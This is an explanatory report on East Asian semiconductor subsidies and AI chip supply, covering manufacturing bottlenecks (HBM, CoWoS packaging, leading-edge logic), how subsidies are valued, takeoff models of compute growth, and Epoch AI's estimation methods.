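# Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese chip subsidies and the supply of AI chips

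## How AI chips are made and how governments pay for chip factories

Semiconductor subsidies are grants, tax reductions and cheap finance that governments give to companies to build or run chip factories. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all offer them. Taiwanese and South Korean companies make most of the parts inside AI accelerators (AI chips), the processors that firms such as Nvidia and Google design for training and running AI models. Subsidies change the world's supply of AI chips only if they pay for capacity to make a part that is in short supply, and only if the company would not have built that capacity anyway. Even then, a new factory takes three to five years to reach full volume, so money committed today mostly affects AI computing power around the end of the decade.

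The timing matters because of AI takeoff, the period in which AI would go from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability, partly by speeding up its own development. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they can help build better systems, which do the research faster still. Running these AI researchers and training models to test their ideas both take compute (computing power), which chips provide. A laboratory with twice as many chips could run twice as many copies of its AI researcher, or twice as many experiments, though its research would not necessarily go twice as fast. According to *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments compiled by the research institute Epoch AI, the number of AI chips and the speed of its growth largely determine how much research, training and deployment the field can do. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for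 AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an Epoch AI estimate that attributes about 40% of past growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips, 27% to better chips and 33% to longer training runs.

### From silicon wafer to server

Nvidia is an American firm that designs chips, including the B300, one of its main accelerators in 2025, and leaves the manufacturing to others. A design takes a year or more, and engineers tailor it to one particular manufacturing process, following a set of rules that the factory supplies. Nvidia then sends the files to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) is the foundry for nearly all leading accelerators.

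TSMC starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, and etch away the areas that the chemical no longer protects. They repeat this over hundreds of steps until transistors and wiring cover the disc. The factory tests the circuits and cuts the wafer into small rectangles called dies. Logic dies do an accelerator's calculations.

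Logic dies sit idle unless data reaches them quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies connected vertically through the silicon, supplies that data. Three companies make almost all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, an American firm with memory factories in Japan and Taiwan. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 80 on its older H100. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), HBM made up about two-thirds of the component cost of the leading AI chips by the end of 2025, up from roughly half at the start of 2024.

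Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and the memory stacks. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), sets them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with much denser wiring than an ordinary package allows. Mistakes here are expensive because the logic dies and memory are wasted along with the package. Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese (Foxconn and Quanta are two of the largest), then build the packages into servers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that about ten weeks pass between the finished logic wafer and the sale of the accelerator. Installing it in a data centre takes longer.

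Every accelerator needs logic, HBM and packaging, so the scarcest of them, called the binding constraint, limits total output. If TSMC can supply logic dies for 1.2 million accelerators and the memory makers can supply HBM for 1 million, only 1 million can be made, and a new logic factory would not raise that number. In the past few years the shortage has moved from packaging to HBM, and Epoch AI expects logic to tighten next. A subsidy that adds capacity for a part that isn't scarce at the time therefore doesn't increase AI chip output.

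### Nodes, wafers and yield

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. The industry names nodes in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser transistors. The number is no longer an exact measurement, and below about 14 nanometres marketing heavily influences it, according to *The chip landscape*, a paper from the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich countries). Still, a factory needs EUV machines at 5 nanometres and below, which is what "leading-edge logic" means in the rest of this report. These machines print patterns with extreme-ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. Memory makers also use them for their most advanced products.

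A factory's capacity is usually measured in wafers per month, the number of wafers it can start each month. The OECD counts in 200-millimetre equivalents, while most figures for leading-edge factories refer to 300-millimetre wafers, which have 2.25 times the area. The measure takes no account of what is on the wafer. *The chip landscape* ranks Taiwan first in logic below 20 nanometres, with 1.55 million wafers a month (about 690,000 at the larger size), and the United States second, with 0.84 million. South Korea leads in commodity memory with 4.58 million. Japan has large overall capacity but is outside the top five for advanced logic. These categories are much wider than AI chips. Advanced logic includes factories that have no EUV machines, and commodity memory includes the storage chips in phones.

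The number of accelerators a wafer produces depends partly on the yield, the share of dies that work. Epoch AI puts it at 50–85% for advanced nodes, and lower for larger dies. Suppose a wafer holds 60 large dies and 70% of them work, leaving 42. The B300 uses two dies, so that is enough for 21 accelerators, of which about 20 survive if packaging succeeds 95% of the time. With these invented but plausible figures, 10,000 wafers a month would produce 200,000 accelerators a month. Raising the die yield from 70% to 80% would increase output by another 14% without new machines, which is why a factory can be much less productive in its first year than in its third.

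Accelerators also differ in computing power, so counting them is not enough. Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This measure is based on specifications, and Epoch AI acknowledges that real performance also depends on factors such as memory and networking.

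### Why a 28-nanometre factory does not help

Capacity in wafers per month does not distinguish a 28-nanometre factory from a 3-nanometre one. The 28-nanometre factory makes microcontrollers, camera sensors and other chips for cars, appliances and industrial equipment. AI processors can be made at 28 nanometres, as Google's first TPU was about a decade ago. But the leading designers now all use 3- and 5-nanometre processes, because older transistors are too large and use too much power to compete.

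The owner also cannot simply switch the factory to a more advanced process, because it has no EUV machines and a chip designed for one process cannot be made on another. *The chip landscape* lists 48 factories that can make logic chips below 20 nanometres, and 96% of them make only those chips. Conversion is possible between neighbouring generations. TSMC is converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre production in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, and can shift some production among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines. It plans to close its oldest plants and reuse the space.

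A 28-nanometre factory could make minor parts for AI servers, but that would raise output only if a shortage of those parts were limiting it. Epoch AI's *FAQ* names leading-edge logic, HBM and CoWoS as the main bottlenecks, so a subsidy for a 28-nanometre plant counts as zero towards AI chip supply.

### Why new capacity takes years

A new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, meaning to raise output and yield to their planned levels, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told analysts in the company's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The company has to build clean rooms, then install and tune the machines, and customers have to approve the chips. Construction of TSMC's second Arizona factory was complete by April 2026, but volume production was due only in the second half of 2027. The company's second Japanese factory,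 also for 3-nanometre chips, is scheduled for 2028.

A lack of money did not obviously limit TSMC's expansion. The company held $106 billion in cash and securities at the end of March 2026 and planned to spend close to $56 billion on capital investment that year. Wei said TSMC was pressing builders and equipment suppliers to deliver sooner, but he still expected supply to stay very tight. A subsidy can do little to shorten the wait for machines, though it can influence where they go.

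The lead time from the decision to build a factory to its first volume output also matters for takeoff. If a takeoff lasted only a year or two, almost all its chips would come from factories that companies had started beforehand. A subsidy introduced during the takeoff would come too late unless it sped up a project already under way.

### The forms of support and the grant equivalent

Governments help chipmakers in several ways, and the headline sums are not comparable. A loan is worth much less to a company than a grant of the same size because it has to be repaid. The common scale is the grant equivalent, which is the cash grant that would be worth the same to the company.

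| Form of support | What the company gets | Grant equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Cash grant | Money it does not repay | The full sum, or a little less if it arrives late |
| Equity stake | Money in exchange for shares | The sum minus what a private investor would pay for the shares |
| Loan | Credit below the market rate | The interest saved, in today's money |
| Guarantee | A state promise to repay the lender if the company cannot | The interest saved, minus any fee |
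| Tax credit | A lower tax bill, usually a percentage of spending on equipment or research | The tax saved, in today's money |
| Power, water and land | Cables, pipes and sites at public expense | The cost the company would otherwise bear |
| Faster permits | An earlier start | The profit from earlier output, which is hard to estimate |

Some of these entries are hard to value. A tax credit is worth nothing to a company with no tax to pay, unless the law allows a refund or lets the company use the credit in a later year. If a new power line serves a whole district, only part of its cost is support for the factory. Faster permits cost the government almost nothing, but during a shortage, opening a factory a few months earlier could be worth more to a chipmaker than a large grant.

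The arithmetic for a loan is simple. Suppose that a government lends a chipmaker 100 units for five years at 2% interest, when a bank would charge 6%. The company repays the 100 at the end. Each year it pays 2 units in interest instead of 6, a saving of 4. Savings in later years are worth less than savings now, so each one has to shrink by the market rate of 6% for every year of waiting. The five savings are then worth 3.77, 3.56, 3.36, 3.17 and 2.99, and they add up to 16.85. The 100-unit loan has a grant equivalent of about 17. In general, for a loan L over n years at a government rate g and a market rate m:

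grant equivalent = L × (m − g) × [1 − (1 + m)^(−n)] ÷ m

The value of the subsidy depends heavily on the market rate, which nobody observes directly when the state is the lender. If a bank would have charged the company 4%, the subsidy in the same loan is worth about 9. If the company is a risky newcomer that would have had to pay 12%, it is worth 36. Repaying the principal in five equal yearly instalments also lowers the value, from 17 to about 10.5 at the original market rate of 6%. If no bank would lend to the company at all, there is no market rate to use in the formula, and the subsidy could be worth nearly the full amount of the loan.

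Counting only grants would miss much of the support governments give chip makers. OECD (2022) separates budgetary support, such as grants and tax breaks, from below-market finance, which covers cheap loans and some guarantees. OECD's *Measuring distortions in international markets* puts total support for 21 large chip companies at more than $50 billion over 2014–18. Cheap debt and equity were a large part of this but were concentrated in one jurisdiction, while all 21 firms received research support and investment incentives. Japan and South Korea rely more on tax concessions than on grants, according to OECD's *Industrial subsidies hit USD 108 billion and reshape global competition* (2026). That finding covers 15 industries together, and a government may well treat chips differently from the others.

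### Announced, budgeted, approved and paid

A subsidy usually passes through four stages, which press reports often mix up. First, a minister announces a programme, whose total may cover ten years and include loans at face value or investment promised by private companies. The legislature then budgets money, which gives a ministry permission to spend. The ministry approves a sum for a particular company and factory, normally as a maximum with conditions. Finally, it pays, often in instalments after the company has bought equipment or met a target. A programme might have 100 units announced, 60 budgeted, 40 approved and 10 paid. Adding these figures would count the same 10 units four times. Tax credits skip most of these stages. The law sets a rate, companies claim the credit, and the cost becomes known only after they file their returns.

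Figures for money actually paid are the most reliable, but they are also the last to appear. The OECD's MAGIC database, now open to the public (OECD, 2026), covers 525 large industrial firms from 2005 to 2024. It records what firms receive instead of what governments say they give (Reuters, *Global subsidies rebound, especially in China, OECD says*, 2026), but its data lag by a year or two. Figures for approved money are a better guide to factories now under construction, although companies can postpone or cancel those projects.

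In *The chip landscape*, a "planned" factory may be five years or more from the start of construction, and one "in production" may have run only its first test wafers. Payment and construction records can show that a factory got public money and when it opened, but not whether the company would have built it without the money. Supply-chain estimates such as Epoch AI's can identify which part was scarce in a given year. They rest on company revenue, analysts' figures and assumed yields, and most of the 90% ranges for chip sales span a factor of about two. They also cover past years, while a subsidised factory affects the market several years ahead. Takeoff models work out what extra compute would do under certain assumptions about AI research, and they take the number of chips as given or derive it from a simple rule. Economic studies come closest to measuring the effect of the subsidy itself,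 but they draw mostly on past generations of chips and on other countries' programmes. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues, 2026) models how chip production knowledge spreads across borders and leaves simulating the size of subsidies' effects to future research.

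## How takeoff models treat chip production

Modelling an AI takeoff requires an estimate of how fast the world can make AI chips. Most modellers use a single growth rate, and none of the models below includes a subsidy. A subsidy could still affect them by changing the amount companies invest, the growth rate of chip output, the lead time, or the ceiling on output, though the same grant can matter in one model and have no effect in another.

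### Davidson's model and the "wake-up"

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how long it would take to get from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive work to AI that can automate all of it. He weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020. His measure of progress is effective compute, which combines physical computation with the quality of the algorithms. For the largest training run:

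effective compute = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic step. Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, though he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

The last term includes chip production. Davidson splits it into the world's total spending on FLOP and the share that goes to the largest run. He expected governments and companies to eventually "wake up" to what AI could be worth and then invest as fast as they could. In the model, this happens once AI can automate about 6% of cognitive work. His full *Takeoff speeds report* argues that after the wake-up, total compute is limited by how quickly the industry can design better chips and manufacture them, and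 no longer by willingness to pay. He therefore treats worldwide spending as a stand-in for the number of chips and ignores any rise in their price.

He put the growth in that number at about 22% a year, compounded continuously, which means multiplying by 1.25 each year or doubling roughly every three years. He based this on three ranges. TSMC's revenue had grown at 14–29% a year, depending on the period, and munitions output in the Second World War mostly grew at 20–45%. A factory takes two to five years to build, which gives 14–35% if the number of factories doubles in that time, an assumption he thought aggressive. He narrowed each range by judgement and averaged the midpoints. Growth below 10% or above 40% would have surprised him, but he described the estimates in this part of the report as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

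The share of the world's chips used in the largest training run could rise by about 75% a year. Spending on that run would then grow 97% a year at first, and 22% a year once the share reached its limit. Including better chips and software, effective compute would grow about fivefold a year at first and 2.5-fold a year later, before counting any help from AI itself.

Before the wake-up, a subsidy could add investment that nobody else was willing to make. Afterwards it has to raise the 22% annual growth in chip numbers, and a small increase shortens the takeoff only slightly. Davidson's simplest calculation divides the 10,000-fold gap by average growth of about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, which gives eight years. If subsidies raised the growth in chip numbers to 24% for the whole period, the takeoff would be about seven weeks shorter. One subsidised factory would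 have a smaller effect, because it adds a fixed amount of output without raising the growth rate.

Davidson's full simulation also covers the effect of AI on its own development. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists three production functions, which are formulas for calculating output from machines, workers and compute. They cover goods and services, hardware research and software research, so chip factories have no function of their own. As AI automates more work, research speeds up and the economy grows, and the larger economy spends more on compute. The only lead time is a delay of about a year before better hardware takes effect, which averages over improvements that need new factories and improvements that don't. Spending on FLOP stops rising when it reaches 10% of world output, though Davidson's simulated economies usually develop fully capable AI first. His best-guess settings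 give a takeoff of five years, and the median across many runs with different plausible settings is three years.

These numbers date from when the industry was smaller. Davidson put the market for AI chips at around $20 billion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts annual capital spending on AI, including data centres, at close to $1 trillion. Much of the wake-up may therefore have happened already, at least among investors. If so, the stage at which public money could easily add investment is largely over.

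### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over much of AI research during 2027. In *Compute Forecast*, one of its supplements, Dean (2025) projected that the world's stock of compute would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or by a factor of about 2.25 a year. He got this rate by multiplying 1.35 for better chips, which continues a past trend, by 1.65 for more chips.

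Dean derived the 1.65 from the supply chain. In 2023 AI accelerators used at most 3% of the output of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre lines, some of which had spare capacity. He calculated that they would still use less than half in 2027 even if AI chip production doubled every year, so he treated packaging and HBM as the limits. TSMC and SK Hynix had indicated growth of about 1.6 times a year. Dean expected them to double their raw capacity annually, but he divided that growth by 1.2 because each new generation of packages and memory stacks is harder to make.

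After 2027, once AI chips have used up the spare capacity on the leading-edge lines, their number can grow only as fast as that capacity. Dean expected growth in chip output to fall to about 1.25 times a year, close to Davidson's 22%. If chips kept improving at 1.35 times a year, the computing power produced annually would take 4.4 years to grow tenfold, compared with 2.9 years at the earlier rate.

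Growth has been faster than Dean projected. He expected the stock to roughly double in 2025, to 18 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI estimates that it tripled, to about 20 million. The totals are close because Epoch AI starts from a lower figure for 2024. Dean may also be wrong about when logic will limit production. He thought wafers were very unlikely to limit AI chips before the end of 2027, but TSMC was already describing supply as very tight in April 2026. If logic is already the limit, the slower growth could come earlier than he expected.

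On Dean's figures, a subsidy for memory or packaging could have raised AI chip output before 2028 if the capacity opened in time. A subsidy for logic would have added nothing until later. He expected 60 million H100-equivalents of new compute in 2027, so an extra 1% of chips that year would have added 600,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.6% of the stock. In his forecast, better AI does not lead to more factories. AI does help to design chips in 2027, but this raises their average performance per unit area only from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100.

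Other forecasters use a wider range. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) takes an earlier estimate that AI chip production could grow by a factor of 1.3 to 2 each year and extends it to 2030, which gives between 7.4 million and 144 million chips a year. Both ends start from the same production figure, so the almost 20-fold difference comes entirely from compounding different growth rates. The resulting uncertainty in output is far larger than the output of any single factory.

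### Epoch AI's GATE model

Davidson assumes that investment speeds up after the wake-up, rather than modelling firms that choose how much to invest to make a profit. GATE, an economic model of AI automation from Epoch AI, calculates an optimal level of investment. For today, that level is $25 trillion, about a quarter of the world's annual output and around 25 times the AI capital spending expected for 2026. Epoch AI calls this result dubious in an essay on lead times.

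GATE calculates chip output from investment and does not very explicitly model work that has to happen in sequence, such as building a factory before installing its machines. A subsidy would lower the cost of investing in the model. But if $25 trillion were already worth spending, a grant of a few billion would hardly change the decision. Real companies invest far less than the model's optimum, so it is useful to know what holds them back when assessing a subsidy.

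| Model | Growth in the number of chips made | Time for output to grow tenfold | Where a subsidy could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, after the wake-up | 1.25 times a year (plausibly 1.1–1.5) | About 10 years (6–23) | The growth rate |
| Dean, to 2027 | 1.65 times a year | 4.6 years | Memory and packaging capacity |
| Dean, after 2027 | 1.25 times a year | About 10 years | Leading-edge logic factories |
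| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 1.3–2 times a year | 3.3–9 years | The growth rate |
| GATE | Follows from investment | Not fixed | The cost of investing |

### Lead times as a brake on investment

Epoch AI attributes the gap between GATE's optimal spending and real spending to uncertainty and waiting. Investors don't know how much revenue a thousandfold increase in compute would bring, so they increase spending in steps. They fund perhaps ten times more compute, deploy the resulting AI, and look at the revenue before deciding on the next step. Each step takes at least as long as the project it funds, and bigger projects take longer.

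A laboratory can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about six months. A new data centre takes one to two years. Supplying around $30 billion of compute requires upgrading a chip factory, which takes about two years because the equipment alone takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. At around $300 billion, existing factories may no longer be enough, and a new leading-edge factory takes four to five years including permits. Overall, the lead time grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. If past trends continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but with these longer lead times it would have one around 2035.

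The one-year estimate is loose. Near the end of the same essay, Epoch AI treats eight months as its central figure and four months as plausible. Some projects move much faster than is typical. xAI, for example, built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Spending has not slowed yet, either. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute spending grew 2.2-fold a year up to mid-2025, but OpenAI's president later testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, triple the figure for 2025. This growth doesn't refute the argument, since the longest delays apply to spending on a larger scale.

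If lead times limit how fast chip production grows, ready sites and early permits help more than a cash grant for a factory that a company has already decided to build, because they let the capacity open sooner. A government can also take on part of the risk that demand will fall short, so that the company orders a factory one step earlier than it otherwise would.

### The staffing limit

Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (2025), conclude that shortages of skilled staff will probably keep manufacturing capacity from providing more than 10^36 FLOP in total by 2034. They say this makes some near-term scenarios for transformative AI less likely, but they still consider a significant expansion plausible.

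An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could perform about 6 × 10^29 operations in a year of non-stop use. If the stock kept growing at Dean's rate of 2.25 times a year until 2034, total computation over those years would still be less than 2 × 10^33. If the 10^36 limit refers to physical operations, it is at least 500 times more than the world would reach on that path. The limit therefore rules out scenarios in which advanced AI needs an enormous amount of raw computation within a decade, but it is little help in judging whether AI chip output could double or triple.

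Davidson also doubted that a company could keep raising output by 30% a year without hiring faster than TSMC had. TSMC's workforce had grown by only about 8% a year, while its revenue grew much faster. TSMC can recruit from its rivals, but that doesn't add workers to the industry as a whole. If two countries subsidise new factories at the same time, they may bid for the same engineers, and part of the subsidies would then go into higher wages.

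Governments can pay for training, and some of it is quick. Entry-level technicians can qualify in a couple of months and a full technician's degree takes about two years, both less than the time it takes to build a factory. But engineers learn much of how to raise the yield of a new process on the job. If these engineers are the scarce group, a training programme started today would help the factories of the 2030s more than those now under construction.

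### Could AI build more chip factories?

In the models discussed so far, the growth rate of chip production is either assumed or depends on human investment. AI could also change it. More chips let companies run more AI, which earns money and does engineering work, and both can go into making more chips. This chip-production feedback loop is one of three possible loops. In the other two, AI improves chip design or the software that runs on chips.

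*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth, and that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude. Subsidies do not affect the limit on chip production. If chip output grew 1.25-fold a year, it would take more than 50 years to reach that limit.

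What matters over a decade is how fast the loop turns, and that depends heavily on the lead time. Suppose that each AI chip earns enough money and does enough work to add r new chips a year, and that these arrive L years later. The stock then settles into growth at a continuous rate g, where

g = r × e^(−gL)

If r = 1, an invented figure, and there is no delay, the stock grows at a continuously compounded rate of 100% a year, which multiplies it by 2.7 each year. A two-year delay lowers the rate to 43%, or 1.5 times a year, and a three-year delay lowers it to 35%, or 1.4 times a year. Cutting three months off the three-year delay speeds up growth about as much as making every chip 10% more productive.

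For growth to become explosive, r would have to keep rising. *Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth* points to the chip industry's record as a reason for doubt. For decades, chipmakers have used better computers to design and make better chips. Their industry has grown faster than the world economy, but its growth hasn't kept accelerating. The comparison is weaker for AI that can do the engineers' jobs, since past computers couldn't do them.

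Even with very capable AI, much of the work of building and running a chip factory is hard to speed up. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength. A wafer can spend months on the production line, and some defects show up only when the factory runs at high volume, so engineers need several rounds of real wafers to raise the yield. AI could analyse each round in minutes, but the next one would still take months. The factory also needs EUV machines from ASML, whose suppliers have slow steps of their own. If AI raised the growth of leading-edge capacity from 14% to 18% a year, the world would have only 11% more capacity after three years than it would without AI.

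That guess is hard to defend for longer periods because it assumes companies will keep using today's methods, which reflect what delay costs them now. If an accelerator were worth far more, companies could build factories before they had customers, run several experiments in parallel and pay suppliers to keep spare capacity. Negele's *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline* examines the steps between a finished chip design and mass production on existing lines, and finds that companies could probably shorten this period further by spending more than currently makes commercial sense.

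Factories can also produce more AI chips without expanding. Better yields would help immediately, but logic factories could add far more by switching from other chips to AI chips. The four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. Moving wafers from phones to accelerators would take some redesign and a lot of money but no new building. The same four designers already used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity, so memory and packaging have no comparable capacity to convert. During a takeoff, the extra chips would come from whichever parts of the supply chain could switch quickly, and new packaging and memory lines might be worth more than another logic factory.

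### Software-driven takeoff

The factories matter less if most AI progress comes from software. In Davidson's equation, doubling software efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, and better software can be used immediately. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year when he wrote. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, he expects the research effort on software to rise more than tenfold, and he guesses that less than a year would pass between human-level AI and AI that far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A factory begun during that period would not open until years after it ended.

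Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, begin with the claim that automating AI research alone would be enough, since the automated researchers would then solve whatever stood in the way of automating everything else. The claim is weakest on experiments, because more AI researchers competing for the same chips may not run proportionally more of them. In Dean's forecast, the leading company spends about 35% of its compute on experiments in 2027 and only 6% on running a million copies of a superhuman AI at 50 times human thinking speed. If progress depends mostly on the number of ideas, existing chips are enough for a very fast takeoff, but if it depends on the number of experiments, software progress slows until more chips arrive.

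### Taking a larger share of existing chips

An individual company's computing power can also grow much faster than the world's chip output. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and other companies' cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic can outbid many of these users. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock tripled.

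A shortage of factories may not slow the largest training runs for some time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the largest AI supercomputer could need 2 million chips in 2030, or between 1% and 27% of that year's production. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined chip manufacturing, power, data and communication delays as possible limits on training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls chip production a significant constraint, but one that probably won't stop the largest models from scaling at current rates before 2030 if investment continues. Its reasoning relies on big companies getting a large share of the available chips.

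Laboratories can outgrow the industry for only a few years, though. Suppose two laboratories together hold 20% of the world's compute and increase that share by a third each year. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that they could grow only as fast as the industry. For them to keep quadrupling their compute every year, annual capital spending would have to more than double each year, even with better chips. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

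How far growth would fall depends on spending. *Slowdown After 2028* considers a case where funding for training systems stops rising. Their compute, which has been growing by a factor of 3.55 a year, would then grow by a factor of only 1.4 a year, as chips became cheaper for the same performance. Dean's rates after 2027 give a factor of about 1.7 a year, because he expects factories to keep expanding.

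If the two laboratories had a 20% share at the end of 2025, that share would double by mid-2028 and reach 80% around the end of 2030. A leading-edge factory that a company decides to build in 2026 would reach full volume between 2029 and 2031. Subsidised capacity would therefore begin to arrive at about the time the leading laboratories could no longer grow by taking chips from others and would depend most on total production.

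## Measurements of what limits AI chip output

Researchers can identify, though imperfectly, which part of the AI chip supply chain is running short. They compare estimates of how many components AI chips use with how many the factories can make, and they look for signs of scarcity such as refused orders.

### The minimum rule

The number of accelerators that companies can make is the smallest of three quotients:

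accelerators = the smallest of (logic wafers ÷ logic wafers per accelerator), (HBM ÷ HBM per accelerator) and (packaging wafers ÷ packaging wafers per accelerator)

Suppose the factories supply these amounts in one month (the supply figures are invented):

| Input | Monthly supply | Needed per accelerator | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 60,000 wafers | 1/20 of a wafer | 1,200,000 accelerators |
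| HBM | 230.4 million gigabytes | 288 gigabytes | 800,000 accelerators |
| Packaging | 60,000 wafers | 1/15 of a wafer | 900,000 accelerators |

Output is 800,000 accelerators, limited by the supply of HBM. If a government pays for a factory that adds 10% to the supply of logic, output does not change. Adding 10% to the supply of HBM raises output to 880,000. Adding 20% provides memory for 960,000 accelerators, but there is packaging capacity for only 900,000, so more than a third of the extra memory goes unused. A subsidy for the scarce input therefore raises output only until another input runs short.

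The rule is not strict, because designers can change how much of each input a chip needs. Nvidia's B200 carries 192 gigabytes of HBM, a third less than the later B300, yet Epoch AI counts each as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. Two B300s use as much HBM as three B200s. If HBM were the only input in short supply, making B200s instead of B300s would raise measured computing power by half, although the chips would run large models less well.

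### How Epoch AI measures component use

Epoch AI tracks the components used by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest American designers of AI chips. It infers the number of chips each company sold, mostly from revenue and prices, then adds unsold chips. For example, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 chips after the United States restricted their export in April 2025. Dividing that sum by the cost of an H20's components gives 600,000–700,000 chips, which matches independent reports.

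The next step converts accelerators into wafers:

logic wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Die size determines how many accelerators' worth of dies fit on a wafer. The formula includes packaging yield because the logic dies in a failed package are lost too. The calculation for packaging wafers is similar. Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars, multiplying the gigabytes in each chip by the price per gigabyte.

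Timing also matters because manufacturers use an accelerator's components weeks before it is sold. Epoch AI applies a lag of ten weeks for logic and eight weeks for packaging and HBM, which places about 77% of the logic and two-thirds of the packaging and HBM in the quarter before the sale.

Epoch AI estimates total supply from manufacturers' revenue. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At $20,000 per wafer, that is about 400,000 wafers, and since TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity, the global figure is about 445,000. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI uses analysts' year-end estimates and assumes steady growth in between. For HBM, it divides a supplier's revenue by the supplier's market share and checks the result against Micron's estimate that the market was worth $35 billion in 2025.

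Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gives each one a range. A Monte Carlo simulation picks a random value from every range and calculates the result, many times over. The published estimate is the median of the results, with a range that contains 90% of them.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four designers used about 12% of the world's 3.2–3.5 million 3- to 5-nanometre wafers and over 90% of its CoWoS packaging and HBM. Its methodology page gives 10% of logic wafers, 87% of packaging and 90% of HBM. Most of the difference in the logic share seems to come from timing. The 12% figure assumes a longer delay between wafer and chip, of 16 weeks, so it compares the chips of 2025 with wafers made between about September 2024 and August 2025. The quarterly estimates on the methodology page add up to 3.8 million wafers for the calendar year. Both versions imply that the four designers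 used around 400,000 logic wafers.

### How far to trust the estimates

Companies report revenue for whole divisions, so Epoch AI has to guess how that revenue splits between individual chips. The simulation draws each value independently, which understates the uncertainty if several values are wrong in the same direction. That could happen if they rely on the same analysts.

Other organisations' estimates are mostly close to Epoch AI's. Epoch AI estimates that AMD used about 55,000 packaging wafers in 2025, and the bank JP Morgan estimates 52,000. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI estimates 81,000 and JP Morgan 96,000, though JP Morgan's figure may include other companies' chips. Epoch AI's quarterly counts of 3-nanometre wafers are 4–13% higher than those of SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. Errors of this size would not close the gap between 12% for logic and 90% for memory.

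A high share is weaker evidence of a shortage for HBM than for packaging. Packaging figures compare use with capacity, so 99% means that the lines were full. HBM figures compare the four designers' purchases with the value of all HBM sold. A share of 97% means that they bought nearly all of it, but the memory makers might still have been able to produce more. Almost all HBM goes into AI chips, so the share would be high even in a glut.

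Separate evidence indicates that HBM was short. According to Epoch AI, all three suppliers had effectively sold out, and large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and even for the EUV machines in them. Customers would have little reason to make that offer if memory factories had spare capacity.

The 12% figure for logic can also mislead, because TSMC was already using most of its leading-edge lines. AI companies got more wafers by outbidding makers of phones and computers, which they could easily afford to do. Epoch AI estimates that logic made up about 13% of the cost of an AI chip's components at the end of 2025, so even a 50% rise in wafer prices would have added only about 7% to that cost. Components are also a small part of the selling price. Epoch AI estimates that the components of Nvidia's H200 cost about $3,480 and that the chip sells for about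 $25,000. With margins that wide, a subsidy that only lowers production costs is unlikely to increase output.

### From packaging to memory to logic

The scarcest input has changed about once a year. The table shows the share of world supply that the four designers used in each of three quarters, according to Epoch AI's methodology page.

| Quarter | CoWoS packaging | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | 98% | 64% |
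| First quarter of 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 84% | 97% |

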